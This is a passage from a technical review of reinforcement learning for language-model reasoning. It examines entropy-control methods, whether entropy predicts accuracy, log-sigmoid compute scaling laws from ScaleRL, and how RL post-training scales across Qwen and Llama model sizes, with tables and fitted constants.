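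| Method | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

GRPO stopped improving, while all three methods that preserved entropy kept improving. The differences were smaller on MATH500, where GRPO reached 76.6% after 400,000 samples and Entrocraft reached 79.9%. Clip-Cov was slightly ahead of Entrocraft at 300,000 samples, then lost two points when its entropy exploded. In shorter runs, Entrocraft raised GRPO's average over three tests from 47.2% to 53.5%, but raised the average of GSPO, a related algorithm, only from 47.4% to 49.8%.

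These are the best results so far for anyone who wants to control entropy. They are less decisive as evidence of entropy's own effect on reward, because a filter that discards responses also changes what the policy learns from, and so fails Woodward's conditions for an intervention. The schedule that worked best also lowers entropy as accuracy rises, much as an ordinary run does, but more slowly.

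Xu and colleagues leave the responses alone and rescale the updates. They add up the estimated entropy change from all the tokens that raise entropy (U) and from all those that reduce it (D). Under GRPO, D far outweighed U in the first 50 steps, when the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from about 0.25 nats towards zero. Their method multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ, where

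λ = (D − U) / (D + U).

If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so they cancel. The method reportedly kept entropy steadier and reached higher accuracy than GRPO, Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov. But it made one update per batch at a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, while the methods that rely on clipping made eight at 10⁻⁶, so the balancing may not account for the whole gain.

### Nineteen versions of one training run

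In the widest comparison, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 19 ways on mathematics problems. Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a factor of about 60. Average accuracy on the five mathematics tests ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%, up from 20.4% before training.

These numbers allow a rough test of the formula. The last column below gives the accuracy the formula predicts when its two constants are chosen to match the untrained model and the ordinary GRPO run (a = 58 and b = 104 percentage points). The exact match to those two runs is therefore not evidence that the formula fits well, but the other runs should also match their predicted values if entropy determined accuracy.

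| Version | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Value on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.366 | 20.4% | 20% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 45% |
| Only tokens with advantages ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 45% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 42% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 33% |
| Entropy held near its initial level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 25% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5% |
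| Only tokens with advantages ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% | −36% |

The entropies are final values while the accuracies come from the best checkpoints, but this mismatch can hardly explain gaps of 20 to 80 points. Accuracy barely changed with entropy and did not follow the curve.

Runs that reached similar entropy with different methods also differed in accuracy. Four methods finished with entropy between 0.19 and 0.21 nats and accuracies of 43.1%, 43.5%, 45.0% and 45.7%, a spread three-quarters as wide as that among all 19 runs. The most accurate of the four gives more or less weight to tokens with positive advantages, depending on whether entropy is above or below a target. The second most accurate of the 19 runs, at 45.5%, had an entropy of only 0.017 nats. Its method adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration, but entropy collapsed anyway. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions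 in RLVR* describes a similar failure in a method that strengthens learning on high-entropy tokens, which magnifies changes in entropy rather than preventing them.

Choosing tokens by their covariance score, as Clip-Cov does, made little difference to average accuracy. When Jin and colleagues instead dropped a small random share of the tokens with positive advantages, accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov.

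Only changing the number of updates per batch gave a result that resembles the curve. Going from one update to two and then four reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.023 and then 0.018 nats, while accuracy rose slightly, from 44.1% to 44.8% and then 45.0%. Under Clip-Higher, extra updates made entropy rise faster instead, so they seem to amplify whatever effect the update rule already has.

Other outcomes did respond to entropy, including *pass@64*, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in 64 attempts. On the mathematics tests, the four runs that ended below 0.02 nats scored between 67.7% and 71.3%, and the ten that ended above 0.1 nats scored between 72.0% and 75.8%. The untrained model scored 68.4%. The pattern did not hold on the coding and instruction-following tests, where the run with the highest entropy had the lowest pass@64.

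GRPO also made the model overconfident. Before training, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, made the overconfidence worse, while a positive bonus of 0.001 reduced it and one of 0.002 reduced it further. Because the overconfidence changed with the size of the bonus, this is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation within one run.

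### Rewards from a coin flip

In most of these experiments, the policy learns from the checker while its entropy changes, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Random rewards help separate them by removing the checker's signal. In the coin-flip runs of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, clipping determined whether entropy fell or rose, and accuracy often improved when entropy rose.

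Chen and colleagues argue against the idea that clipping taught the model something about mathematics by favouring responses it already found likely. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation the learning signal without clipping is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. Under random rewards, clipping mainly affected entropy and the size of the updates. Update size matters too. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 in 100 steps, then collapsed when its gradients exploded around step 150.

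In their account, lower entropy helps a model that is already mostly right on the training problems and reinforces the errors of one that is mostly wrong. Their results rule out a fixed relationship between entropy and accuracy, but don't settle whether very low entropy eventually stops a policy from learning.

### A resource that is spent or a by-product of learning?

Cui and colleagues treat entropy as a resource. Training improves a policy by sampling different responses and reinforcing the ones that work, so improvement stops once the responses are all alike. In GRPO, for example, a group of responses with equal rewards has zero advantages. This reading explains why GRPO levels off early, why KL-Cov helped most on the hardest contests, and why the methods that preserve entropy kept improving in the long runs of Li and colleagues.

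It also fits the losses in pass@64. Yu and colleagues saw similar losses with GTPO, a variant of GRPO that drove entropy almost to zero early in training. When its 3B and 7B models answered each MATH500 problem once, their accuracy was within three points of GRPO's. But their pass@64 fell from 92.8% and 94.8% before training to 85.6% and 89.6% after it.

On the other reading, entropy falls because the policy is learning. Yu and colleagues provide a mechanism. They compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions and found more token entropy in the wrong ones for all 12 trained models, clearly so for ten. For each question, the average entropy is

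H = p · H_correct + (1 − p) · H_wrong,

where p is the pass rate. Suppose correct responses average 0.2 nats and wrong ones 0.4. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26 nats, although neither kind of response has become more certain. Accuracy and entropy then lie on a straight line, which the recorded averages could not distinguish from the exponential. The mechanism can't account for the whole collapse, because in this example it could never take entropy below 0.2 nats.

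The by-product reading explains why ordinary runs follow such a regular curve, and why they stop following it as soon as someone changes entropy by other means. It also explains how accuracy can more than double while entropy stays near its starting value, which should be impossible if accuracy can rise only when entropy falls. The gains from KL-Cov and Entrocraft are less easily explained this way. Defenders of the reading can reply that these methods also change which responses and tokens the policy learns from, which could help for reasons unrelated to entropy.

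The evidence favours the by-product reading of the formula, because the relationship it describes does not hold constant when entropy is changed. A weaker version of the resource reading is still consistent with the evidence: a policy needs some entropy to keep learning, but entropy does not convert into accuracy at a fixed rate. Differences in the length of the experiments may explain much of the disagreement. Clip-Higher was no better than GRPO on AIME 2025 after 100,000 samples, but it was four points ahead after 400,000. Jin and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems, so their runs may have ended before low entropy could limit learning.

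## Forecasts of long training runs: pass rate against compute

Short experiments can rank training methods wrongly, because a method that learns quickly may also stop improving early. Running every method to the end would settle the ranking, but few groups could afford it. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, looked for a curve to fit to the first part of a run and use to predict the rest.

### The odds of the gain grow as a power of compute

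Their log-sigmoid law for the pass rate R after C GPU-hours is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

The law is easier to read in terms of s, the share of the total gain that the run has achieved so far, which is (R − R0) / (A − R0). Substituting this gives s = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B), and rearranging gives

s / (1 − s) = (C/Cmid)^B.

The left side is the odds of the gain, which is the gain achieved so far divided by the gain still to come. The odds equal 1 at the midpoint, and each doubling of compute multiplies them by 2^B. The odds therefore form a straight line with slope B when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes.

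For the longest run, the fitted exponent B was 1.7, so each doubling of compute multiplied the odds by about 3.2.

| Compute, in multiples of the midpoint | Odds | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 91% |
| 10 | 50.1 | 98% |

With this exponent, going from 10% to 90% of the gain requires about a 13-fold increase in compute. With an exponent of 1.09, which Khatri and colleagues found for coding problems in a mixed run, it requires about a 56-fold increase.

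Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling is approximately (A − R0)(Cmid/C)^B. This is a power law of the kind used in pre-training, so the two types of curve differ mainly early and midway through a run.

Khatri and colleagues treat B as a measure of efficiency, but a larger B helps only after the midpoint, Cmid. Suppose two runs have the same midpoint, one with B = 1 and the other with B = 2. At half the midpoint, the first has achieved 33% of its total gain and the second 20%. At twice the midpoint, the figures are 67% and 80%. A developer who wants early results would therefore do better to look for a small Cmid first.

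### The training runs

Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. A typical run used 80 processors, 64 to generate responses and 16 to update the model. The model had about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and about 2,000 for its solution. If it reached the reasoning limit, the software inserted a message that time was up, so that the model would answer.

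Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, extending runs when a change made training stable enough. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 16,000 GPU-hours alongside variants that each reversed one choice. Finally, they used their longest runs, of 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, to test the recipe with larger batches, longer responses, a larger model, and a mixture of mathematics and code.

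The fits to the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems in the standard set-up. During this phase the pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly, though the less stable recipes often stalled for a while.

Pre-training studies also commonly drop early points, but here doing so removes a good part of the curve. The standard ScaleRL run has a fitted midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.92, so the first 27% of the gain comes before the cut-off. In such runs, the slow start at the bottom of the S-shaped curve is therefore mostly extrapolated backwards from later points. The measurements constrain the upper part of the curve much better, and the forecasts depend on that part.

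### Two long forecasts

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter run and continued training to 100,000. They also fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout and continued to 45,000. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts, and only 17 billion of its parameters are active for each token. In both cases, later measurements followed the extrapolated curve closely. The same was true of the 16,000-hour runs, whose second halves they forecast from the first 8,000 hours.

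These forecasts cover large amounts of compute, and no one had published comparable ones for reinforcement learning on language models at this scale. But much of the added compute went into the flat part of the curve. The published constants show how much of its gain each run had already achieved when the fitting stopped. The last column gives an upper bound on the rise left to predict, because it assumes a starting pass rate of zero and the models started higher.

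| Run | Fit ended (GPU-hours) | Run ended (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at end of run | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% | 3.1 points |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% | 5.7 points |
| 8B, standard ScaleRL | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% | 4.3 points |

A forecast that the pass rate would stay at its 50,000 GPU-hour level would have been wrong by about three points at most. If the run started from a pass rate of 40%, the law predicts a rise of only 1.2 points over the second half. A log-linear law with the same level and slope at 50,000 GPU-hours predicts a rise of 1.9 points, so the two forecasts end less than a point apart even though only the first law has a ceiling.

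A log-linear law would fit the whole of the earlier run much less well, because the pass rate had already begun to level off. The success of the long forecast is therefore good evidence that training stayed stable and that nothing unexpected happened after the levelling off began, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the law. A harder test would be to fit only the data up to near the midpoint, about 10,900 GPU-hours for the large-batch run, and predict the remaining half of the gain.

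### Changes that raised the ceiling

The comparisons started from an algorithm close to GRPO, with Clip-Higher and no KL penalty. In these early experiments, the loss function had one of the largest effects on the ceiling A. CISPO, a loss from MiniMax, limits only the weight of each token and still uses tokens that the clipped loss of GRPO and DAPO would drop. GSPO, which compares probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens, reached a ceiling similar to CISPO's. Both ceilings were much higher than that of the DAPO loss.

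Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, both on the processors that generate responses and on those that update the model. The two groups of processors run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training loss contains the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors distort the updates.

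The ceiling, A, also depended on the upper clipping limit in the DAPO loss. Raising the limit increased A up to a point and then reduced it. This complicates the evidence on Clip-Higher, because results at one limit may not hold at others.

Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model raised the ceiling in the long runs. These are the fitted constants:

| Run | Midpoint Cmid (GPU-hours) | Exponent B | Ceiling A |
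|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 768 responses per batch | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 responses per batch | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 responses per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Scout exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. By contrast, changing the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch fixed, had almost no effect on the curves.

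The batch-size runs are also relevant to the entropy formula. Entropy changed in nearly the same way over the training steps in runs with 768 and 2,048 responses per batch, but the large-batch run did much better on outside tests at every stage. Khatri and colleagues concluded that entropy does not reliably predict performance, which agrees with the experiments that changed entropy directly.

Comparing standard and long-response runs shows why a developer would want to know the ceiling. The next table uses the published constants for both kinds of run and assumes that each starts at a pass rate of 40%.

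| GPU-hours | Standard responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 54.8% | 43.0% |
| 8,000 | 58.9% | 48.4% |
| 16,000 | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| 28,000 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.1% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, long responses look like the worse choice because their pass rate is almost 12 points lower. Under these assumptions, the curves cross at about 28,000 hours, and long responses end up three points ahead.

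### Changes that mainly saved compute

Other choices had more effect on how fast a run approached its ceiling than on the ceiling itself. In the usual asynchronous version of PPO, the generating processors finish a batch of responses before the training processors make several updates with it, and part of the hardware sits idle. PipelineRL removes much of this waiting by sending new parameters to the generating processors after every update, even in the middle of a response. The later tokens in that response then come from a more recent policy, so the training data stays closer to what the current policy would generate.

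Khatri and colleagues put several familiar adjustments in the same group: how to average the loss over tokens and responses, how to scale the advantages, and which problems to show again. Their final recipe permanently removes a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. It also excludes a problem from the loss when its responses are all right or all wrong.

The paper is not consistent about which choices affect the ceiling and which affect efficiency. Its abstract lists the asynchronous method among the choices that barely change the ceiling, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that change it. The abstract also lists the choice of problems under efficiency, although removing easy problems raised the fitted ceiling in the early experiments. In slides for ICLR 2026, Khatri and colleagues listed the loss function and numerical precision under the ceiling, and the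 asynchronous method and choice of problems under efficiency.

Some of this ambiguity comes from measuring compute in GPU-hours, which include idle time. PipelineRL reduces idle time and may also improve the learning itself. A plot against GPU-hours shows the combined benefit, which is what matters to a developer paying for GPU time, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

### Why the ceilings moved closer together

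Seven variants of ScaleRL, each reversing one design choice, provided a second test of these effects. The restored choices included the DAPO loss, the lower precision and the older asynchronous method. After 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly all the variants had fitted ceilings within 0.02 of one another. Even the precision change, worth nine points in the early experiments, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

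One reason is that the choices overlap in what they fix. Lower precision does much more damage with GRPO or DAPO losses, which are sensitive to errors in the probability ratios, than with CISPO. The precision fix therefore helps less when CISPO is already in use, but it does improve results with the DAPO loss. Undoing one choice at a time can make both look unnecessary, although undoing them together might lower the ceiling considerably.

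Khatri and colleagues kept both for this reason. On Scout, removing the precision fix did worsen the results. CISPO also performed nearly the same across several settings of its clipping limit, while the DAPO loss needed careful tuning. GSPO was about as insensitive to its settings as CISPO, but some of its runs suddenly collapsed, and on Scout they did not recover when restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

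The length of the early runs is another likely reason. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard ScaleRL run had achieved only about 70% of its gain. Without the first 1,500 hours, a run of that length provides about 17 measurements for estimating the ceiling, midpoint and exponent. A recipe that learns slowly can look very similar to one with a low ceiling.

The standard run's constants give a curve that starts at a pass rate of 40% and has a ceiling of 61%. A second curve with the same starting point, a ceiling of 66%, a midpoint of 3,361 hours and an exponent of 1.60 stays within 0.4 percentage points of the first between 1,500 and 4,000 hours, which is about the sampling error of one measurement. By 16,000 hours, the curves are 3.6 points apart. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, similarly judged that nobody can identify the ceiling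 reliably without a run long enough for the curve to flatten.

This ambiguity could explain apparent ceiling effects of a few points. It less convincingly explains the nine-point effect of precision, where the overlap between choices and the instability of the early recipes probably matter more.

Since the ceilings were so similar, Khatri and colleagues gave all the variants the same average ceiling and refitted the curves to compare their exponents. ScaleRL had an exponent of 2.01, and the version with the DAPO loss had 1.77. This is a sensible way to compare efficiency, but any remaining difference in ceilings then appears as a difference in efficiency. The practical gap is modest, since with equal midpoints the two exponents would give 94% and 92% of the gain at four times the midpoint compute.

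The law kept its form when the experimenters changed the recipe, as long as training remained stable. The relation between reward and entropy held up much less well when it was tested with interventions of its own. A applies to a particular combination of model, data and recipe, so it is not a limit on what reinforcement learning could get out of the model. A developer can change the recipe but, according to the ICLR slides, cannot "fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer".

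### A power law through the same measurements

For a pass rate, the power law familiar from pre-training would be

R(C) = A − D/C^B,

where D is another fitted constant. Khatri and colleagues tried it on their longest run.

| GPU-hours used for the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the log-sigmoid law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

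The run levelled off near 0.65, so the power law was badly wrong in the first case and still too high in the second. It gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late measurements, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours.

The power law fails because it is steepest at the start and flattens from then on. According to the log-sigmoid fit, the run had achieved only 3% of its gain at 1,500 GPU-hours and 21% at 5,000, so progress was still speeding up during part of those windows. To fit that part, the power law has to flatten too slowly, which raises its ceiling. Late in the run, the two laws have nearly the same form and their ceilings agree.

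This is a strong argument against using a simple power law from the beginning of a run. It doesn't show that the log-sigmoid law is better than the many other curves that rise slowly, speed up and level off, because it was compared only with the power law.

The stability of the log-sigmoid ceiling is also less impressive given how few measurements the later starting point removes. The paper reports about 75 measurements for the whole run, which matches 7,400 steps with one measurement every 100. A fit that stops at 50,000 GPU-hours would have about half of them. If all steps took about the same time, moving the start of the window from 1,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours removes only two or three points. Removing so few points changed the power law's ceiling by 0.26, which is remarkable. The log-sigmoid ceiling barely changed, which is less surprising because that law can accommodate a slow start.

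Fitting the whole run, from 0 to 100,000 GPU-hours, raised the ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowered the exponent from 1.70 to 1.56. Including the earliest points made no difference when the fit stopped at 50,000 hours, so the change must have come from the second half of the run. The pass rate was evidently levelling off slightly more slowly than forecast. The change is small compared with the variation between runs, but only a longer run could show whether it continues.

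### Search limits and the margin of error

Fitting A, B and Cmid all at once was difficult, so Khatri and colleagues tried every ceiling (A) from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, together with 100 midpoints (Cmid) between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They fitted B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

This procedure could not return a ceiling above 0.80. The limit probably did not affect the long runs, whose ceilings were between 0.585 and 0.71, but it matters more if the same search is used on a short run. If the short run's data are compatible with any ceiling above 0.70, the limit makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and a best fit near 0.80 may reflect the limit rather than the data.

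"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" estimates its margin of error from three training runs of ScaleRL. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and the paper uses ±0.02 as the margin for comparing recipes. Repeating runs of this size is expensive, and many studies in this area report only one run per method. Three runs still give a very rough estimate. If the three ceilings spanned the full 0.03, the estimated standard deviation between runs would be about 0.018, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.02 about 40% of the time.

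By this estimate, the margin is too narrow to serve as a test of significance. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 with higher precision is far larger than that margin. The rise from 0.610 to 0.645 with a larger batch is less certain, because it rests on one long run and would be only about 1.4 standard errors, but better results on outside tests make it more credible. Differences of one or two hundredths between the variants of ScaleRL mean very little.

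The three repeats also used the same recipe and model. A less stable recipe would probably vary more, so the same margin may not apply to the baseline methods that ScaleRL outperformed.

### Recipes that broke down

A fitted curve that only rises cannot predict a collapse. The baseline algorithm became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO after about 6,000. Khatri and colleagues therefore limited the long forecasts to recipes that remained stable. In their comparison of published recipes, the extended runs of stable ones, such as ScaleRL and MiniMax's, closely followed the forecasts.

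This considerably limits the claim of predictability. A developer with a new recipe wants to know whether the run will reach its predicted ceiling. That depends partly on whether the run will remain stable, which the curve cannot predict. If researchers judged stability only by whether the pass rate kept rising smoothly, the claim that stable runs are predictable would be close to circular.

The share of responses cut off at the length limit is a partly independent warning sign. With 768 responses per batch, training typically became unstable once this share reached 10 to 15%, and performance did not recover without intervention. The share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training in the standard 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL run, and it stayed below 2% on Scout. The large-batch run sometimes came close to 7% but remained stable, perhaps because each batch still had plenty of complete responses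 to learn from.

A developer can therefore use the curve to estimate the final pass rate of a healthy run, and the cut-off rate to judge whether the current run is still healthy. No one has shown how far ahead the cut-off rate predicts a breakdown, or whether the same thresholds apply to tasks that need much longer responses.

### Held-out problems from the training collection

Testing on problems from the training collection suits forecasting, as testing on held-out text does for pre-training scaling laws. But A is then a ceiling only for that collection of mathematics problems.

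Performance on outside tests often moved in the same direction as the held-out pass rate. On AIME 2024, ScaleRL kept improving with compute, and the larger batch, longer responses and larger model all helped. But runs with smaller batches stopped improving on outside tests while their held-out pass rate continued to rise. In those runs, an accurate forecast of the held-out pass rate could still have misled a developer who cared about other problems. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully study generalization beyond the training collection.

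The joint run on mathematics and code gives some evidence from a different task, as the law fitted each task separately and the extended run followed both forecasts. The ceilings were similar, at 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code, but the exponents differed, at 2.05 and 1.09. The same run can evidently produce quite different curves depending on the problems used to measure it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also report in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the training mixture and the test domain.

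In *How to scale RL* (2025), a post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert welcomes the work but calls it most useful for comparing design choices. He considers pre-training laws more fundamental, partly because accuracy on problems like those used in training is a more limited measure than the ability to predict text. He also notes that the experiments use essentially one mathematics collection and offer no method for choosing a base model. In his group's experience, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to solve most problems of this kind. Harder problems could therefore produce a different curve, or no visible curve within an affordable run.

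Lambert describes the forecasts as using a quarter of the compute to predict the other three-quarters. The forecasts for the main runs extrapolated less far, with fits that used half of the compute for the 8-billion-parameter model and a little over a third for Scout.

Cameron Wolfe's overview, *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, distinguishes pre-training laws, which combine many runs with models of different sizes to predict the loss of a model not yet trained, from the log-sigmoid law, which extends a run that has already begun. The 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling of 0.61 gave no basis for predicting 0.71 for Scout. Wolfe also notes that GPU-hours depend heavily on the software, so the midpoint from one laboratory may be of little use in another, even for the same model and problems.

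## Comparisons across models and data: do the fitted coefficients carry over?

Khatri and colleagues forecast each long run from its early portion, but a developer choosing a base model or deciding how much to spend on reinforcement learning would like to know the coefficients before the run starts. Looking for a pattern in the coefficients requires comparing many runs that differ in model size, training data or pre-training. Two groups published such comparisons in 2026.

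### Test loss from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO on both base and instruction-tuned models and repeated each configuration three times. Their measure, the *test loss* L, is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, so it equals one minus the pass rate. They fitted

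log L = −k(N) log C + E(N),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and N is the number of parameters. On logarithmic axes, each model follows a straight line with its own steepness k and height E. With k = 0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79.

This power law has no floor, so with unlimited compute the error rate would fall to zero. The prediction has little practical meaning for the smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the fitted k is about 0.047, so halving the error rate would take 2.5 million times as much compute.

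Larger models have steeper lines, but the advantage levels off:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N).

Kmax is the steepness that very large models approach, and N0 is the model size at which steepness reaches half of Kmax. Tan and colleagues estimated these constants in two ways: from the early steps of every model, to forecast the rest of its run, and from only the smaller models, to forecast the largest. They applied the same procedure to Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The last column below gives the steepness that each pair of constants implies for the largest model.

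| Models | Data used for the fit | Kmax | N0 (billions) | R² | k of largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | early steps | 0.135 | 13.1 | 0.996 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5 base | smaller models | 0.152 | 17.4 | 0.994 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | early steps | 0.128 | 17.3 | 0.997 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | smaller models | 0.144 | 28.3 | 0.995 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 instruct | early steps | 0.089 | 11.3 | 0.998 | 0.077 |
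| Llama 3 instruct | smaller models | 0.074 | 8.5 | 0.995 | 0.066 |

For Qwen, fits to the smaller models predicted the steepness of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The two estimates differ by 7% for the base model and hardly at all for the instruction-tuned one. The limit Kmax is much less certain because it describes models larger than any in the experiment. For the instruction-tuned models, N0 is 17 billion in one fit and 28 billion in the other, yet both fits give the same steepness at 72 billion parameters.

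The law has the same form for Llama as for Qwen, but different coefficients. The early-step fits imply that ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by 21% for the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model and by 16% for the largest Llama model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the optimization process, rather than the architecture, governs the scaling. That may be true of the law's form, but a developer would still have to measure the coefficients for a new model family.

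The paper measures forecast error only with R², which here makes the equation look better at predicting the course of a run than it is. The final loss ranges from 0.94 for the smallest base model to 0.44 for the largest, and an equation with a separate height for each size captures most of that spread without predicting anything about the course of a run. If the data varied as much as the final losses do, an R² of 0.995 would correspond to a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points. That would still be a good forecast, since repeated Qwen runs differed by about as much.

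Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), which sets the height of each model's line. From the smaller models, we can therefore predict how steeply the largest model's line falls, but not its height.

The fitted values of k are also less regular than the smooth formula suggests. In the first version of the paper, which stopped at 14 billion parameters, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted each size separately and found a k of 0.034 for the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and 0.017 for the 3-billion one. The later formula gives 0.014 and 0.025. The first version also found that larger models did better at every level of compute. The later version added 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, and the 32-billion one did better than the 72-billion one at low compute because the same compute allowed more training steps.

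### Repeated problems

Tan and colleagues also fitted the loss against D, the number of training examples the model had processed, and got similar coefficients. The similarity is not independent support for the law. If responses keep the same length, a given model's compute is proportional to D, so the slopes for compute and D have to agree.

D counts a problem each time the model trains on it, and a separate experiment suggests that this is reasonable. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a fixed total number of examples, drawn from progressively smaller sets of problems. Going through a set 25 times gave about the same final loss as using every problem once, but at 100 repeats the models clearly overfitted. Up to 25 repeats, the length of training matters more than the number of distinct problems, at least for mathematics problems sorted from easy to hard, as these were.

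### An S-shaped curve through the same runs

An appendix to the 2026 paper fits the same runs with a different equation:

L = F(N) + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D0)^β).

F(N) is the loss that remains after unlimited training, λ(N) is the loss that training can remove, and D0 is the number of examples at which half of that removable loss is gone. Replacing L with one minus the pass rate gives the log-sigmoid law, with examples in place of compute. The ceiling is 1 − F, the total gain is λ and the midpoint is D0. Tan and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 30% of each base model's run, and the rest of the run followed it closely.

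| Base model | Midpoint D0 (examples) | Total gain λ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 5,110 | 7.3 |
| 7B | 3,726 | 18.8 |
| 14B | 4,555 | 25.2 |
| 32B | 3,576 | 32.8 |
| 72B | 5,862 | 30.8 |

The total gain grows with model size up to 32 billion parameters and then stops growing. The midpoint shows no trend with model size and stays between 3,600 and 5,900 examples across a 24-fold range of sizes. If that held more widely, a developer could estimate the midpoint in advance by counting examples instead of GPU-hours. But five runs on one dataset are weak evidence for this. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues had to fit both λ and D0 to the model's own data even when they took everything else from smaller models. They left the S-shaped law out of the main text because too many of its parts remain undetermined.

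The same measurements therefore fit a law with a ceiling and a law without one.

### From the log-sigmoid law to a straight line

Shen and colleagues could not determine the ceiling in most of their runs. To describe the runs without it, they replaced the log-sigmoid law with its tangent in four steps.

We can write the pass rate as R = R0 + (A − R0)s, where s is again the share of the gain achieved so far.

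Next, find how fast R rises for each tenfold increase in compute. Because the odds s/(1 − s) grow as C^B, differentiating with respect to log₁₀ C gives a slope of

m = 2.303 · B · (A − R0) · s(1 − s).

The slope is close to zero at the beginning, where s is near 0, and at the end, where s is near 1. It is greatest at the midpoint.

Then choose a reference amount of compute, Cref, and replace the curve with its tangent there:

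R(C) ≈ Rref + m (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref).

This is the log-linear law. The last step is to fit Rref and m directly to each run by least squares, which removes the need to estimate the ceiling, midpoint and exponent.

In the two invented curves compared earlier in the discussion of underdetermination, the logarithmic curve is the tangent to the saturating one at 1,000 GPU-hours. A tangent at the midpoint differs from the saturating curve by at most 2% of the total gain while s is between 27% and 73%. That interval covers a 55-fold range of compute with an exponent of 0.5, but only a threefold range with the exponent of 1.7 from Khatri and colleagues' longest run.

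In this simplified form, m combines the exponent, the total gain and the position on the curve. A model's slope may therefore be steep because its ceiling is high, its curve is sharp, or the measurements lie near the curve's midpoint. Shen and colleagues found that where the measurements fall on the curve mattered for their easiest chess puzzles. The strongest models had small slopes on these puzzles because they had almost finished improving.

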